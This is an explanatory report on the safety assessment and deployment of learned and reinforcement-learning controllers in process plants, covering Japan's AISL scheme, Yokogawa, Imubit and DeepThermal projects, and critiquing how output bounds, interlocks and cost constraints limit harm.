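Suppose a policy controls the steam valve on a distillation column. A separate program rejects any opening above 60%, and a high-pressure trip with its own gauge can shut off the steam. If the policy commands a 95% opening, the program blocks it and the pressure doesn't rise. But if the condenser loses its cooling water while the policy is commanding 50%, which is normally safe, the program allows the command because it is within the limit. The pressure then rises, and the trip has to shut off the steam.

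Owners often use output bounds like the program in this example, but not every output bound meets the council's definition. A limit written into the policy's own software may restrict the valve in the same way, but a fault in that software could disable both the policy and the limit. The Darmstadt heating network had a fallback to its old rule-based controller, which resembles an external safety mechanism in function. The fallback would qualify as one only if its designers could justify it by functional-safety methods.

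### The AI safety level

The procedure produces an AI safety level (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, which expresses how strongly the plant needs the learned component to avoid harmful mistakes. The council adapted the scale from a general guideline on machine-learning quality by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AISL 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower values subdivide the range below SIL 1, where the functional-safety standards set no special requirements. The decimals only rank the levels, so 0.2 does not mean twice as safe as 0.1.

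Assessors determine the level by estimating the worst harm a misjudgment could cause and how far a person could prevent it. The council's table, slightly condensed, combines the two estimates. "SIL" marks the council's starred cells, which require a full SIL assessment to determine the level.

| Severity of a misjudgment | Output goes directly to the plant | A person confirms the component's decision | The component only supplies information for a person's decision |
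|---|---|---|---|
| I: death, disabling injury or many serious injuries; or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL | SIL | SIL |
| II: injury needing medical attention; or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | SIL | SIL | 0.2 |
| III: scratches at most; direct damage below ¥10 million | SIL | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| III′: as III, but the people at risk can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| IV: no injury, insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

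If injury and damage fall in different rows, the more severe row applies. Direct damage includes the costs of repair, cleaning, disposal and emergency response but excludes lost production, which companies can count separately.

An external safety mechanism lowers the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, but cannot remove a star. Assessors consider an independent safety-related system earlier in the calculation, because it can reduce the harm a misjudgment would cause and so move the case to a lower row. They can count such a system only if they have confirmed its reliability by functional-safety methods.

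The table omits likelihood. A normal SIL assessment considers how often a dangerous situation would arise, but the council assumes a high frequency in every case. This assumption is cautious and also practical, since a new policy has no history for estimating how often it makes serious mistakes.

Before using the table, the assessors check whether the functional-safety standards apply to the equipment. If they do, the SIL assessment normally comes first. The assessors may skip it if an existing study, such as a HAZOP, has confirmed that the plant is safe, or if verified independent systems keep the plant safe despite any misjudgment. They must still consult the table afterwards, and if the result is starred, they go back to the SIL assessment. They can also redesign the system, perhaps by adding independent protection or giving operators a larger role, and start again.

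If the SIL assessment assigns the learned component no SIL, its AISL comes from the table, and a starred cell becomes AISL 0.2. If the assessment gives the component a SIL 1 function, its level is AISL 1. The council prohibits anything higher, so another redesign is needed if the component would have to provide SIL 2.

The prohibition applies only to safety functions, so a policy may still control dangerous equipment. For example, it may run the steam valve on a column that needs SIL 2 overpressure protection, provided that conventional equipment supplies the protection. A SIL 1 function that acts only occasionally may fail, on average, between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, which is a modest requirement for protective equipment. But the council warns that meeting AISL 1 does not qualify a learned component for SIL 1 use, because the component must also conform to IEC 61508.

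The council based the prohibition on international discussions of functional safety as of March 2021 and promised to follow later developments in future editions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. Owners of learned plant controllers have mostly relied on conventional safety functions.

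### One column taken through the table

Suppose a policy chooses the steam setting for a small column. The worst setting it could choose would foul the equipment and spoil some product, with no injury worse than a scratch and ¥6 million in cleaning and disposal costs, so the severity is III.

If an operator confirms every setting, the table gives AISL 0.2. If the company adds a qualifying external safety mechanism that rejects settings outside a safe range, the level falls to 0.1.

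If the company now removes the operator and lets the policy set the valve directly, the policy falls in a starred cell even with the external safety mechanism, and the company must carry out a SIL assessment. If the assessment shows that the mechanism and the plant's other conventional systems provide all the protection needed, the policy has no SIL and its level is 0.2. If it shows that the policy itself must prevent the fouling with SIL 1 reliability, the level rises to 1.

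An interlock can also lower the level. Suppose a high-temperature interlock with its own sensor and valve shuts off the steam before any fouling occurs, and the company has verified that it is reliable. The worst outcome is then an unplanned stop with negligible direct damage, which is severity IV, so the level is 0.

In the bottom row the level is 0 whether or not a person approves the settings. Once a company has shown that its interlocks make a misjudgment harmless, the table gives it no reason to require an operator's approval. Safety then depends on whether the company is right about the interlocks. The council insists on evidence of their reliability, but its table doesn't account for how often a policy would trigger them, which HSE requires designers to consider. A company can also leave the lost production from each stop out of the severity estimate, though the council suggests a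 higher level where the risk of such losses remains.

The two columns that involve a person are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. In the council's example of operation optimisation, the component calculates the best operating values and an operator decides whether to use them. The council classes this as supplying information, but it could almost as easily be classed as a person confirming the component's decision, especially after months in which the operator has accepted nearly every value. The choice matters at severity II, where one classification requires a SIL assessment and the other gives AISL 0.2.

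### What developers have to do at each level

The AISL determines how thoroughly developers must control quality. At AISL 0, ordinary quality control is enough. AISL 0.1 requires the first of three tiers of quality control, AISL 0.2 the second and AISL 1 the third. The tiers cover eight subjects, including the range of situations in the data, the correctness and stability of the trained model, and maintaining quality during operation. For example, the first tier requires developers to investigate and record the main causes of poor quality. The second requires a reasonably complete engineering analysis of those risks and their effects on the whole system. Developers may also satisfy a requirement by explaining why it does not apply.

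The guideline has a separate scale for performance, from 0 to 2, based on how much the owner needs the component to meet its targets. Level 1 requires the first tier and level 2 requires the second, and whichever scale is stricter decides the tier. A policy that interlocks have made harmless may therefore still need second-tier work because the owner relies on it to save energy.

The council notes that IEC 61508 requires particular development techniques for software instead of a failure probability, because such a probability is difficult to set. An AISL of 0.2 therefore means that developers have to follow a certain process, and it cannot be converted into the chance of a bad valve command. When companies set numerical targets for dangerous misjudgments, the council suggests the SIL 1 range as a possible reference.

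In the guideline's advice on operation optimisation, the council assumes that an RL policy will train partly on a simulator. It wants developers to verify the simulator fully and include disturbances such as weather in the data. It also requires tests before start-up, which rules out putting an untested RL system into service at a plant and letting it improve as it runs.

The guideline also warns that optimizing a policy's target to the limit can make the plant less stable, and recommends restricting the policy's output range to counter this. During operation, staff should check the policy's outputs regularly and confirm that the raw materials stay within the expected range. Developers should decide in advance how they will test an updated version.

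The council advises companies to update the model when they change equipment or operating procedures, because such changes affect its output. Yokogawa, however, claimed in 2023 that the model controlling the butadiene column could stay in use after the plant was modified. Even if that was true, the council's advice would have prompted a review.

The guideline also exempts developers from bringing the rate of dangerous recommendations close to zero if an external safety mechanism and an operator's judgment keep those recommendations from reaching the plant. This exemption suits advisory mode. In closed-loop mode there is no operator's judgment, so the exemption has to rest on the conventional systems alone.

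### Who makes the assessment

The owner and its suppliers assess their own system. In the council's typical arrangement, the staff responsible for the plant's control systems set the AISL, and quality-assurance staff, some of whom may come from the vendor, check the work. How independent the checkers are depends on the standards the plant follows. Environment and safety staff and the operators' managers act as reviewers. The council says reviewers need not read or understand the guideline, which is surprising for those who review the safety mechanisms that the AISL depends on.

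The hardest part of the work is listing what could go wrong, because a hazard that nobody thinks of is left out of the severity estimate. In *On Best Practice of Quality Management for ML-Based Systems*, Hiroshi Maruyama reviews quality control in three machine-learning systems in commercial use. He finds that methods of listing hazards differ greatly between fields, and that applying the general guidelines to real projects still takes much trial and error. He proposes a collection of good practice for each field. The plant guideline partly does this with its examples, and it can draw on HAZOP, which process engineers already know.

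In *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*, Kawai, Onodera and colleagues use the procedure as the basis for a draft covering nuclear power plants. They keep the division between risk avoidance and performance but rework the simple assessment of the AISL because the risks in a nuclear plant differ from those in general industry.

### Yokogawa and JSR's record

Two of the seven worked cases concern operation optimisation. For each, the council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the system, its relationship to other equipment and the qualities its developers wanted, but gives no AISL.

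Yokogawa and JSR's system uses RL to choose energy-saving settings for a distillation column. It reads data such as feed rate, temperature and the amount of material produced. The companies wanted it to match manual operation first, then save energy by making finer adjustments than an operator would. They also hoped to need fewer people on round-the-clock shifts.

In the record, the policy only recommends settings, and operators judge from experience whether they are reasonable. To avoid risk, the companies require that the policy not cause conditions beyond the equipment's allowable safety specifications and that its output be stable in varied conditions.

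To meet the former, they limited the output to a range corresponding to those specifications. Like any output bound, this restricts the settings but not the resulting conditions. For the latter, they required the "prediction accuracy" of the operating parameters to stay above a certain level. They do not define accuracy for a policy that learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. If they meant agreement with what operators had done, a high score would show that the policy behaved conventionally, and the measure could give a low score to a better setting that no operator had tried.

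The policy was trained on simulator data, and the companies tested it on a year of data from the real column. The data covered every season, but the test has the same limits as any check against past records.

The council published this record in March 2021, about ten months before the policy took direct control of two valves. Direct control removed the operator's approval, one of the two factors in the table. If the worst misjudgment was severity III, the column would have gone from level 0.1 or 0.2 to requiring a SIL assessment. If independent protection had already reduced the severity to IV, the level would have stayed at 0.

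Butadiene is flammable, so a misjudgment would probably not be harmless without such protection. The interlocks that stayed in force are consistent with severity IV, but the companies have not named the relevant trips, so an outside reader cannot tell which row of the table applied when the operators stopped giving their approval.

### ENEOS and Preferred Networks' record

The oil company ENEOS and Preferred Networks described a more ambitious system that sends its operating values straight to the plant. People monitor the process, and interlocks and safety valves remain in place. The system is separate from the Yokkaichi column, which JSR still owned at the time.

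The system uses supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that include the correct answer. It learns how past flows, temperatures, pressures and liquid levels relate to later results such as product properties. It then calculates the operating values that should keep the plant stable and give the best combination of output and energy use. The system appears closer to model predictive control with a learned model than to an RL policy, but the safety question is much the same because a learned program's output reaches the equipment without anyone approving it.

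ENEOS gave safety as one reason for the project. Fires and leaks at Japanese sites handling dangerous materials were not declining, experienced operators were retiring, and the company expected automation to reduce operating mistakes. It also wanted the plant to be able to run with few staff in an emergency such as an epidemic. The record describes automatic operation as a vision for the future, at a time when people still ran the plant day and night, so it is evidence of the companies' plans and not of the system's performance.

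Like Yokogawa and JSR, the two companies limited the output to a safe operating range. They also required the system to indicate when plant conditions were outside those covered by its training. A learned model can produce a precise-looking output in conditions absent from its training, and an operator who only monitors the process may have no other sign that the output is unreliable. The companies therefore wanted in particular to limit the error of reporting unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

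The published requirement is to keep that error below "a certain level", but it gives no figure. The record also does not describe what happens after a warning. The system might hold its last settings, hand over to conventional control, or continue until an operator intervenes, and these options would have very different consequences during a fast upset. A warning also does not help if the measurements look normal but something unmeasured has changed, such as a pipe becoming partly blocked.

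For performance, the companies aimed to bring the number of DCS alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible and to keep the combined monetary value of production and energy efficiency above a set level. The council reports a performance level of 2 for the monetary target, which alone requires the developers to apply the second tier of quality control.

The safety level is harder to infer. Because the output goes directly to the plant, severities I to III all require a SIL assessment, and only insignificant damage or harm that people can easily avoid is exempt. The interlocks and safety valves might reduce the severity enough to qualify for the exemption, but the summary does not show how much reduction the companies attributed to them.

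## Later deployments in gas processing and refining

Yokogawa (2025) announced on 29 October that several learned controllers, which it calls agents, were running part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They use FKDPP, the same algorithm Yokogawa used on the butadiene column. The software company Imubit claims more than 100 closed-loop controllers in refining and other industries. Big West Oil, a refiner in Utah, is one of the few owners that have described theirs in public.

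### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

The Fadhili agents control the acid gas removal unit, which removes the carbon dioxide and toxic hydrogen sulphide that raw natural gas can contain. In the usual design, the gas rises through a column against a falling stream of amine solution, which absorbs both. A second column heats the solution with steam to drive off the absorbed gases, and pumps return the solution to the first column. Increasing the amine flow or the steam gives cleaner gas but uses more energy.

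Yokogawa says the agents have cut amine and steam use by 10% to 15% and power use by around 5%. It also reports a steadier process and much less manual intervention. These are initial results, and the company does not state the baseline, which could be manual operation, PID loops or an existing APC program. "Amine usage" could also mean either the solution pumped around the unit or the chemical lost and replaced.

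The most useful missing figure is the purity of the treated gas. A plant can save amine and steam by letting the gas leave closer to its permitted limit, so the savings alone do not show that the agents control the unit better.

All the figures come from Yokogawa. Its announcement quotes Khalid Y. Al Qahtani, a senior vice president at Aramco Engineering Services, who welcomes the project but gives no figures. A later trade article, Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, repeats the results and still describes the detailed evaluation as under way.

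Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated their reliability and introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit at a time. The company does not mention a period of operator approval like the six months at Yokkaichi, or say when each phase began.

Yokogawa says the Fadhili agents control the unit "directly and autonomously". At Yokkaichi, direct control meant choosing valve openings, but Yokogawa does not specify whether the Fadhili agents set valve openings or controller setpoints, or which measurements they use. It also does not disclose who sets the agents' limits, how operators switch them off or what happens when a signal is lost.

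The only protective measure Yokogawa describes is connecting the agents to CENTUM VP, its DCS, to use the existing plant's safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds, without naming a source, that the interlocks stayed fully intact and that engineers used simulation to test how the agents behaved near operating boundaries.

Yokogawa has also tried FKDPP in advisory mode at Craft Bank, a brewery in Kyoto Prefecture. The algorithm produced a temperature schedule for fermentation, and the brewmaster reviewed it and set the temperatures by hand. Control Global reports that the brewery shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240. The comparison is clearer than Fadhili's because the brewery had previously kept the temperature constant, but it comes from a single proof of concept.

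### How Imubit trains its controllers

Imubit's controllers are neural networks, but that alone does not make them RL policies. A company could also train a network to copy its operators or to make predictions for model predictive control (MPC).

*Controller training based on historical data* (Cohen and Cohen, 2021), a patent assigned to Imubit's Israeli company, describes a method with two networks. A predictor learns from plant records how measurements will change at the next time step. A controller then trains on the predictor. From a chosen starting condition, the controller sets the manipulated variables, the predictor calculates the response, and this repeats for perhaps 100 steps. A reward formula scores the run, and the training program adjusts the controller to raise the score before the next run.

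This is RL because the controller learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Cohen and Cohen in one place call the training of both networks "supervised learning", but the controller has no correct answers to copy. They also list policy-gradient methods, a standard family of RL algorithms, among the ways to train it. Imubit's *Software from the Leaders in Closed Loop AI Optimization* describes the product as "offline reinforcement learning", where "offline" means that the trial and error takes place on the predictor, away from the plant.

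One reward in the patent, rewritten slightly, is

R = Σ [−β₁·max(P − Pₘₐₓ, 0) − β₂·|Q − Q₀| + β₃·F·c]

The sum runs over the steps of a practice run. P is a pressure and Pₘₐₓ is its limit, Q is product quality and Q₀ is its target, and F is the product flow and c is the product's price. The user sets the weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ between 0 and 1. As in the Darmstadt heating network, exceeding the limit only incurs a penalty, which enough extra product can outweigh.

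If training covers many combinations of prices and weights, plant staff can change these values while the controller runs. In *Answering the Important Questions*, a set of replies to customers, Imubit marketing manager Buenemann (2024) explains that some plants send prices to the controller automatically and others type them in. A typing error in a price could therefore change how the controller runs the unit.

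The predictor can learn only what the records contain. Legrande and McCloud (2025), in *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond*, warn that the predictor will not learn a setpoint's full effect if that setpoint has hardly moved in the unit's recorded history. Big West had to change how it stored data before it could start, because its historian had compressed the records too heavily. Cohen and Cohen propose training the controller only after the predictor has passed an accuracy test on stored data. That test covers situations the plant has been in, but the controller also practises on hypothetical ones, where the predictor's errors are harder to detect.

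Tan (2026), in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, writes that Imubit's system "continuously learns", but the company's other descriptions point to periodic retraining rather than experiments on the live plant. According to Imubit's *One model of your plant*, the deployed controller is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same move. Engineers can therefore reproduce a decision, but they still have to judge whether it was a good one.

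When a plant changes, Buenemann says, Imubit typically needs at least two months of data from the new operating regime, then up to two weeks to retrain the controller. She does not say whether the old controller keeps running in the meantime.

### Two columns at Big West Oil

Big West's refinery in North Salt Lake processes about 36,000 barrels a day. Legrande works for the refinery and McCloud for Imubit, so their account comes from both the owner and the vendor.

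The company began with the debutaniser, a distillation column that separates gasoline from lighter products of the catalytic cracker. The column was undersized and ran almost constantly near or beyond its flood point. When a column floods, rising vapour holds up the liquid that should run down, and separation worsens. Operators prioritised keeping the column stable and out of flood over running it at its limits, but they had no consistent method, and results varied between operators.

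The controller adjusts the reboiler's heat and the temperature of the returning reflux. Legrande and McCloud report in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) that throughput increased by 2% compared with earlier control by operators. They do not give the dates, the feed rates or the length of the comparison. They also report that the column's operation improved significantly within a day or two.

Another controller runs a column that strips light material out of diesel. Diesel must meet a minimum flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite. Big West had kept its diesel 5 to 10 °F above that minimum because the column often flooded and the measurement was uncertain. PTQ reports that the flash point varied less once the controller was in use, and operators gradually lowered their target by about 4 to 5 °F. That leaves a margin of about 5 to 6 °F if the earlier margin was 10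 °F, but only about 1 °F or less if it was 5 °F.

Imubit and the refinery had also built a program to estimate the flash point in real time, and the operators relied on it when they lowered the target. Some of the saving might therefore have been possible without RL.

### What the controller writes and who limits it

Imubit's controllers write setpoints to an APC program or to the DCS, and the existing loops continue to move the valves. Buenemann says the controllers usually read new data every three to five minutes, but the interval can range from one minute to an hour. Legrande and McCloud do not specify which system the Big West controllers write to. The refinery had evaluated APC several times and thought it would take too many resources, so a direct connection to the DCS is more likely.

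Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* explains that operators can change the controller's constraints and the size of its moves, but only within ranges set by engineers. An operator can tighten a limit during a disturbance but cannot widen it beyond what the engineers have allowed. Big West trained its operators to set constraints and targets, but Legrande and McCloud do not report the values.

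Imubit also says that the controller always stays within the limits engineers set. Software can enforce limits on setpoints but not on flooding, which the controller can only try to avoid using the moves it has learned.

Cohen and Cohen describe firmer limits that could supplement the reward. A hard rule prevents both the controller and people from entering a forbidden value, while a soft rule restricts only the controller. Their proposed screen shows how much these rules restrict the controller. A record of this would help outsiders judge how much a plant depends on its output bounds, but Legrande and McCloud do not provide one for Big West.

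### Switching off and losing a signal

Operators at Big West can turn the controllers off, and Legrande and McCloud advise in PTQ that a company should build the deepest trust with these employees. They do not say whether the DCS then holds the last setpoints or returns to earlier ones. If the controller had been running a column close to flooding, holding the last setpoints could leave the operator little time to react.

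In the patent's design, an operator can also override a single manipulated variable, and the controller compensates with the others. If the operator fixes the reflux temperature, for example, the controller might change the reboiler heat. To stop the controller from adjusting anything on the column, the operator would have to take it out of service.

If a manipulated or controlled variable becomes unavailable without warning, Buenemann says, "the model will turn itself off." Engineers can prepare the controller for planned outages, such as those of an instrument on a line used only part of the time. They can also define bad values and specify how the controller should respond to them.

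The patent describes a different option, in which the predictor learns to work with missing readings. Control could then continue through a sensor failure, but with less information. The published accounts do not show whether Big West uses this option.

Any of these methods could miss a sensor that sticks at a believable value. Buenemann does not explain how the DCS would respond if the controller's computer stopped or lost its connection.

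Imubit generally advises customers to test a controller in advisory mode and then let plant management approve closed-loop control. Its *Process control with AI, from APC to closed loop* lists completed operator training and working safety interlocks among the conditions, and calls for interlocks that keep the plant safe if the controller fails or disengages. Legrande and McCloud do not mention interlocks in their account of the debutaniser. They say senior operators checked the model's predictions, but do not report a period in which operators approved each move.

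### Several controllers in one plant

Yokogawa calls the Fadhili agents "coordinated" without explaining how. If one agent controlled the amine flow and another the steam, the amine agent might reduce the flow to save pumping power. Each litre of amine would then absorb more acid gas, so the steam agent would add heat to remove the gas from the amine. The cleaner amine would absorb gas better, and the amine agent would reduce the flow again. The two agents could use more energy than before, or keep reversing each other's changes, while each stayed within its output bounds.

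Engineers can discourage this by training the agents together on one simulator with a shared reward, so that a move that creates extra cost elsewhere lowers the reward for both. Yokogawa has not disclosed whether the Fadhili agents are parts of one factorial policy or separately trained controllers. Because the agents were introduced in phases, each new one changed the conditions for those already running, and the company does not say whether it retrained the earlier ones.

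Cohen and Cohen suggest that a plant could have a separate predictor for each unit and a single controller for all of them. Using one controller prevents conflict between controllers, but switching it off would affect every unit. They also describe using several controllers, each with its own share of the predictions and manipulated variables, but give no rule for settling conflicts between them.

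Imubit says in *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* that controllers on units supplying the same pool of product can use the same prices and costs. Shared prices and costs give the controllers a common aim, but they may still compete for limited equipment. If a refinery has 10 tonnes an hour of spare steam and two controllers each set their unit to use 8, their combined demand is 6 tonnes an hour too high, even if both use correct prices. In PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), Tan presents coordination across several refinery units as a possible next step but names no refinery that does it. Legrande and McCloud do not say whether the two Big West controllers exchange information.

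### How far the technology has spread

Buenemann counted more than 70 live applications in mid-2024, over 20 of them on catalytic crackers. Legrande and McCloud reported more than 90 in refining the following year, and Imubit now claims over 100 across refining, chemicals, cement and mining. These are the vendor's counts of applications rather than plants, and one refinery may have several controllers.

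Imubit's published results also vary in what they measure. At one unnamed refinery with three distillation columns, Imubit reports 2% to 3% more jet fuel than with the existing APC alone. Beating APC is a harder test than beating manual control, the baseline at Yokkaichi, but Imubit gives neither the period nor the underlying data. It also advertises a 33% reduction in furnace downtime, but this came from predicting fouling and studying which crude oil to use, so it is little evidence of how well closed-loop control works.

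Imubit now estimates the increase in refining margins at $0.25 a barrel. It gave a figure of $0.30 to $0.50 in a launch announcement, which PCNE published as *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry*. Imubit does not explain the difference.

Some other refinery projects described as AI optimisation do not control equipment. Zawya's *Emerson and Aramco deploy AI solution aimed at higher refinery yield*, for example, describes models that Aramco uses to plan production across its refineries. The fuel company Preem began working with Imubit in 2025 on closed-loop control of a catalytic cracker at Lysekil in Sweden, but Imubit's description of the project includes no results.

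## Coal-fired boilers tuned from past operating data

DeepThermal is a system for coal-fired power stations in China. Its policy, like those of Imubit's controllers, is trained on a model learned from plant records. Its developers have published the equations they use to limit the effect of the model's errors. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report its use at four stations: Shanxi Xingneng, Huadian Xinzhou Guangyu, and the Nanning and Langfang stations of state-owned CHN Energy. They did the work at JD, a Chinese e-commerce company that also sells software to cities and industry. The policy recommended settings on a screen, and operators changed the boiler's controls themselves.

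### From the screen to the boiler

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, and blowers send the powder and air into the furnace at 20 to 48 points. The burning coal should form one large fireball in the centre. Its heat turns water into steam, which drives a turbine. Too little air leaves unburnt carbon in the ash, and too much carries heat up the chimney. Operators also have to hold the furnace slightly below atmospheric pressure, keep the steam within temperature and pressure limits, match electricity demand and limit emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx).

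Combustion depends on 70 to 100 continuously adjustable settings, and Zhan and colleagues say that most Chinese stations relied heavily on their operators' experience to choose them. Modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90% to 94%. Raising efficiency by another half a percentage point on a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

DeepThermal's screens show each control's current setting above the policy's recommendation. The recommendation appears in red when the two values are far apart and in yellow when they are moderately far apart. The developers copied the layout of each station's distributed control system so that operators could find the matching control quickly. Operators could also type in information that no sensor supplied, such as the coal's chemical properties.

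This is advisory mode. The colours show how far a setting is from the policy's recommendation, so a safe setting can be marked red, and the recommended change may be riskier. Zhan and colleagues do not report how many recommendations the operators rejected or whether large changes needed a supervisor's permission.

Some press coverage suggested that the system made the changes itself. Hu, in *JD builds AI control system that can save China's thermal power plants*, wrote that it "automatically adjusts" boilers. JD was ambiguous. In *JD iCity to Digitalize One More Thermal Power Plant with AI*, a post on the company's blog, Yang (2020) mentioned both "dynamic tuning" and guidance for plant workers. The developers were more specific, and in the 2022 version of their paper they still described operators making the changes. JD won a contract at Langfang in December 2020, after the published trials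 there, and may later have supplied a more automatic system, but it has not described one.

Yang also presented less reliance on high-level experts as a benefit. But this could weaken operator approval as a safeguard, because the person approving a recommendation needs enough expertise to recognise a bad one.

### Learning from actions other people took

DeepThermal learned its policy by offline RL from past operating records, without experimenting on the boiler. Each record contains the boiler's state, the operators' action, the next state, the reward and a penalty for any broken limits. The developers used one to two years of records from each station and left out older ones because worn or altered equipment behaves differently. At Nanning, they started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. Across the stations, they merged similar measurements and controls into 100 to 170 state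 values and 30 to 50 actions. Sampling every 20 to 30 seconds gave them one to two million records for training.

The main difficulty is distributional shift. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling plant start-ups and changes of product grade, explains that it is hard to estimate the value of combinations of state and action that are missing from the past data. Suppose operators never opened a certain air valve beyond 70%. A network trained on their records can estimate the value of opening it to 90%, but only by extrapolating. Training looks for the action with the highest estimated return, so it tends to select actions whose value is overestimated. If the estimate for 90% is too high, no bad result corrects it, because nobody tries that setting.

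Zhan and colleagues thought that simply keeping the policy close to the operators' behaviour would be too conservative, because they wanted it to improve on the operators. They built a simulator from the same operating records so that the policy could practise other actions, and restricted how much it could learn from the simulator's less reliable predictions.

### A simulator with its own errors

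The simulator is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Its three blocks follow the order of the physical process. The first predicts conditions in the coal mills, the second uses that prediction to predict the fire, and the third uses the predicted fire to predict the steam. This structure helps make up for missing measurements, since parts of the furnace are too hot for sensors.

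The developers trained the simulator to predict ten steps ahead, or about three to five minutes, and added noise to the inputs during training to reduce the effect of small measurement errors. But the simulator learned from the operators' records too, so it has the same gaps as the data it is meant to supplement.

The simulator's published accuracy is hard to interpret. The 2022 version of the paper gives a root-mean-square error of 0.000654 and a mean absolute error of 0.00155, without units. A root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the mean absolute error for the same predictions, so at least one figure is wrong or mislabelled. The February 2021 preprint by Zhan and colleagues has the same inconsistency, with a mean absolute error ten times as large. Several of the rival models' errors also changed by a factor of 10 or 100 between the versions. The simulator may still be good, but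 these figures are not enough to judge its accuracy.

### Penalising unfamiliar actions

The training method, called MORE, checks every simulated step twice before the policy learns from it.

Before using a simulated step, the program adds small random changes to the simulator's input and measures how much the prediction varies. A large variation suggests that the prediction is unreliable, so the program discards the step. The cut-off comes from the real records. With a setting of 70%, for example, the program keeps a simulated step only if its variation is below the 70th percentile for the real records.

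A second network then estimates p, a measure of how common the combination of state and action is in the records. If p is above a threshold lₚ, the simulated reward stays as it is. Otherwise the program reduces the reward r to

r / (1 + κ(lₚ − p))

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, the value used in the developers' benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward. The policy trains on a mixture of real records, familiar simulated steps and penalised ones.

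The penalty changes only the reward. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar air setting will keep the furnace pressure within its limit, the penalty lowers the setting's reward but leaves its predicted safety cost at zero.

The developers also tested MORE on simulated robots. A looser first check gave better results where the simulator was accurate and worse results where it was not. They describe MORE as superior to other algorithms, although it came first in only two of the six tests. They do not give the thresholds used for the boilers, so it is unclear how far the recommendations could move from the operators' usual practice.

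These checks apply during training. The developers do not describe an on-screen warning to operators when the boiler enters unfamiliar conditions. ENEOS and Preferred Networks required such a warning in their system in Japan.

### A limit on average cost

Zhan and colleagues wrote the safety limits as costs, separate from the reward. The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to combustion efficiency and 0.2 to the reduction in NOx. Breaking a limit on load, furnace pressure or temperature adds a positive cost, and experts chose the relative weights of these costs. Training then looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

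maximise R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ l

Here r and c are the reward and combined cost at each step, γ is the discount factor, l is the permitted cost, and E is the average over all possible runs.

A policy can satisfy this constraint and still break a limit. Suppose a run that exceeds the furnace-pressure limit has a discounted cost of 10, every other run has zero cost, and l is 0.1. A policy that exceeds the limit in one run out of 100 has an average cost of exactly 0.1, which the constraint permits. The constraint accounts for the size of a violation only through the cost assigned to it.

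Adding the costs together also lets the policy offset one kind of violation with another, for example by breaking the steam-temperature limit less often and the pressure limit more often. Discounting gives later violations less weight. With γ at 0.99 and 30-second steps, a violation an hour away counts about 30% as much as an immediate one.

Setting l to zero would in principle rule out every violation, because nothing can offset a positive cost. But the program relies on learned estimates of cost, so it would still miss any violation those estimates failed to predict. The developers do not give the value of l they used for the boilers.

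To apply the constraint, the program trains two kinds of network, which estimate the future reward Q_r and the future cost Q_c of an action. It then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

Q_r − λ(Q_c − l)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes cost. It rises when the average estimated cost is above l and falls, though never below zero, when the average is below l. The developers choose the permitted total and the relative weights, and training adjusts λ. In the Darmstadt heating network, the designers had to set the equivalent penalty by hand. λ is not used after training, so it cannot stop the finished policy from recommending a harmful setting.

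The program trains two reward networks and uses the lower estimate, which counteracts overoptimism. It trains only one cost network, so it lacks the equivalent precaution for cost, which would be to train two and use the higher estimate.

In the preprint, Zhan and colleagues listed strict satisfaction of constraints and robustness to sensor errors among the problems still needing research. Their 2022 conference paper omits this list and calls the result of training a "safe policy".

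### Six short trials

The developers report three trials at Nanning and three at Langfang, each at a different load. Operators adjusted the boiler according to the policy's recommendations, and the developers compared the readings with those at the start.

| Station and load | Largest rise in efficiency, in percentage points | NOx |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning, 270 MW | 0.52 | Roughly stable |
| Nanning, 290 MW | 0.31 | Roughly stable |
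| Nanning, 310 MW | 0.48 | Roughly stable |
| Langfang, 200 MW | 0.65 | Fell from about 128 to 119 mg per cubic metre |
| Langfang, 250 MW | 0.56 | Roughly stable |
| Langfang, 300 MW | 0.51 | No figures in the text |

The gains appeared within about an hour. Zhan and colleagues report that the trials lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, although the last one at Langfang ran for just over two. Other readings also suggested better combustion. At Langfang, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 °C to 128.1 °C in the 200 MW trial, and carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38% in the 300 MW trial. Engineers often calculate boiler efficiency from readings like these, so they may not independently confirm the gain.

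The reported rise is the difference between the starting value and the highest value reached afterwards. A fluctuating reading will usually rise above its starting value at some point within an hour even if nobody touches the controls, so this measure tends to exaggerate the lasting gain. Coal quality could also have changed during a trial, and some of the gain could have come from the extra attention operators gave the boiler. A fairer comparison would have alternated periods with and without the policy at the same load, with operators equally attentive in both.

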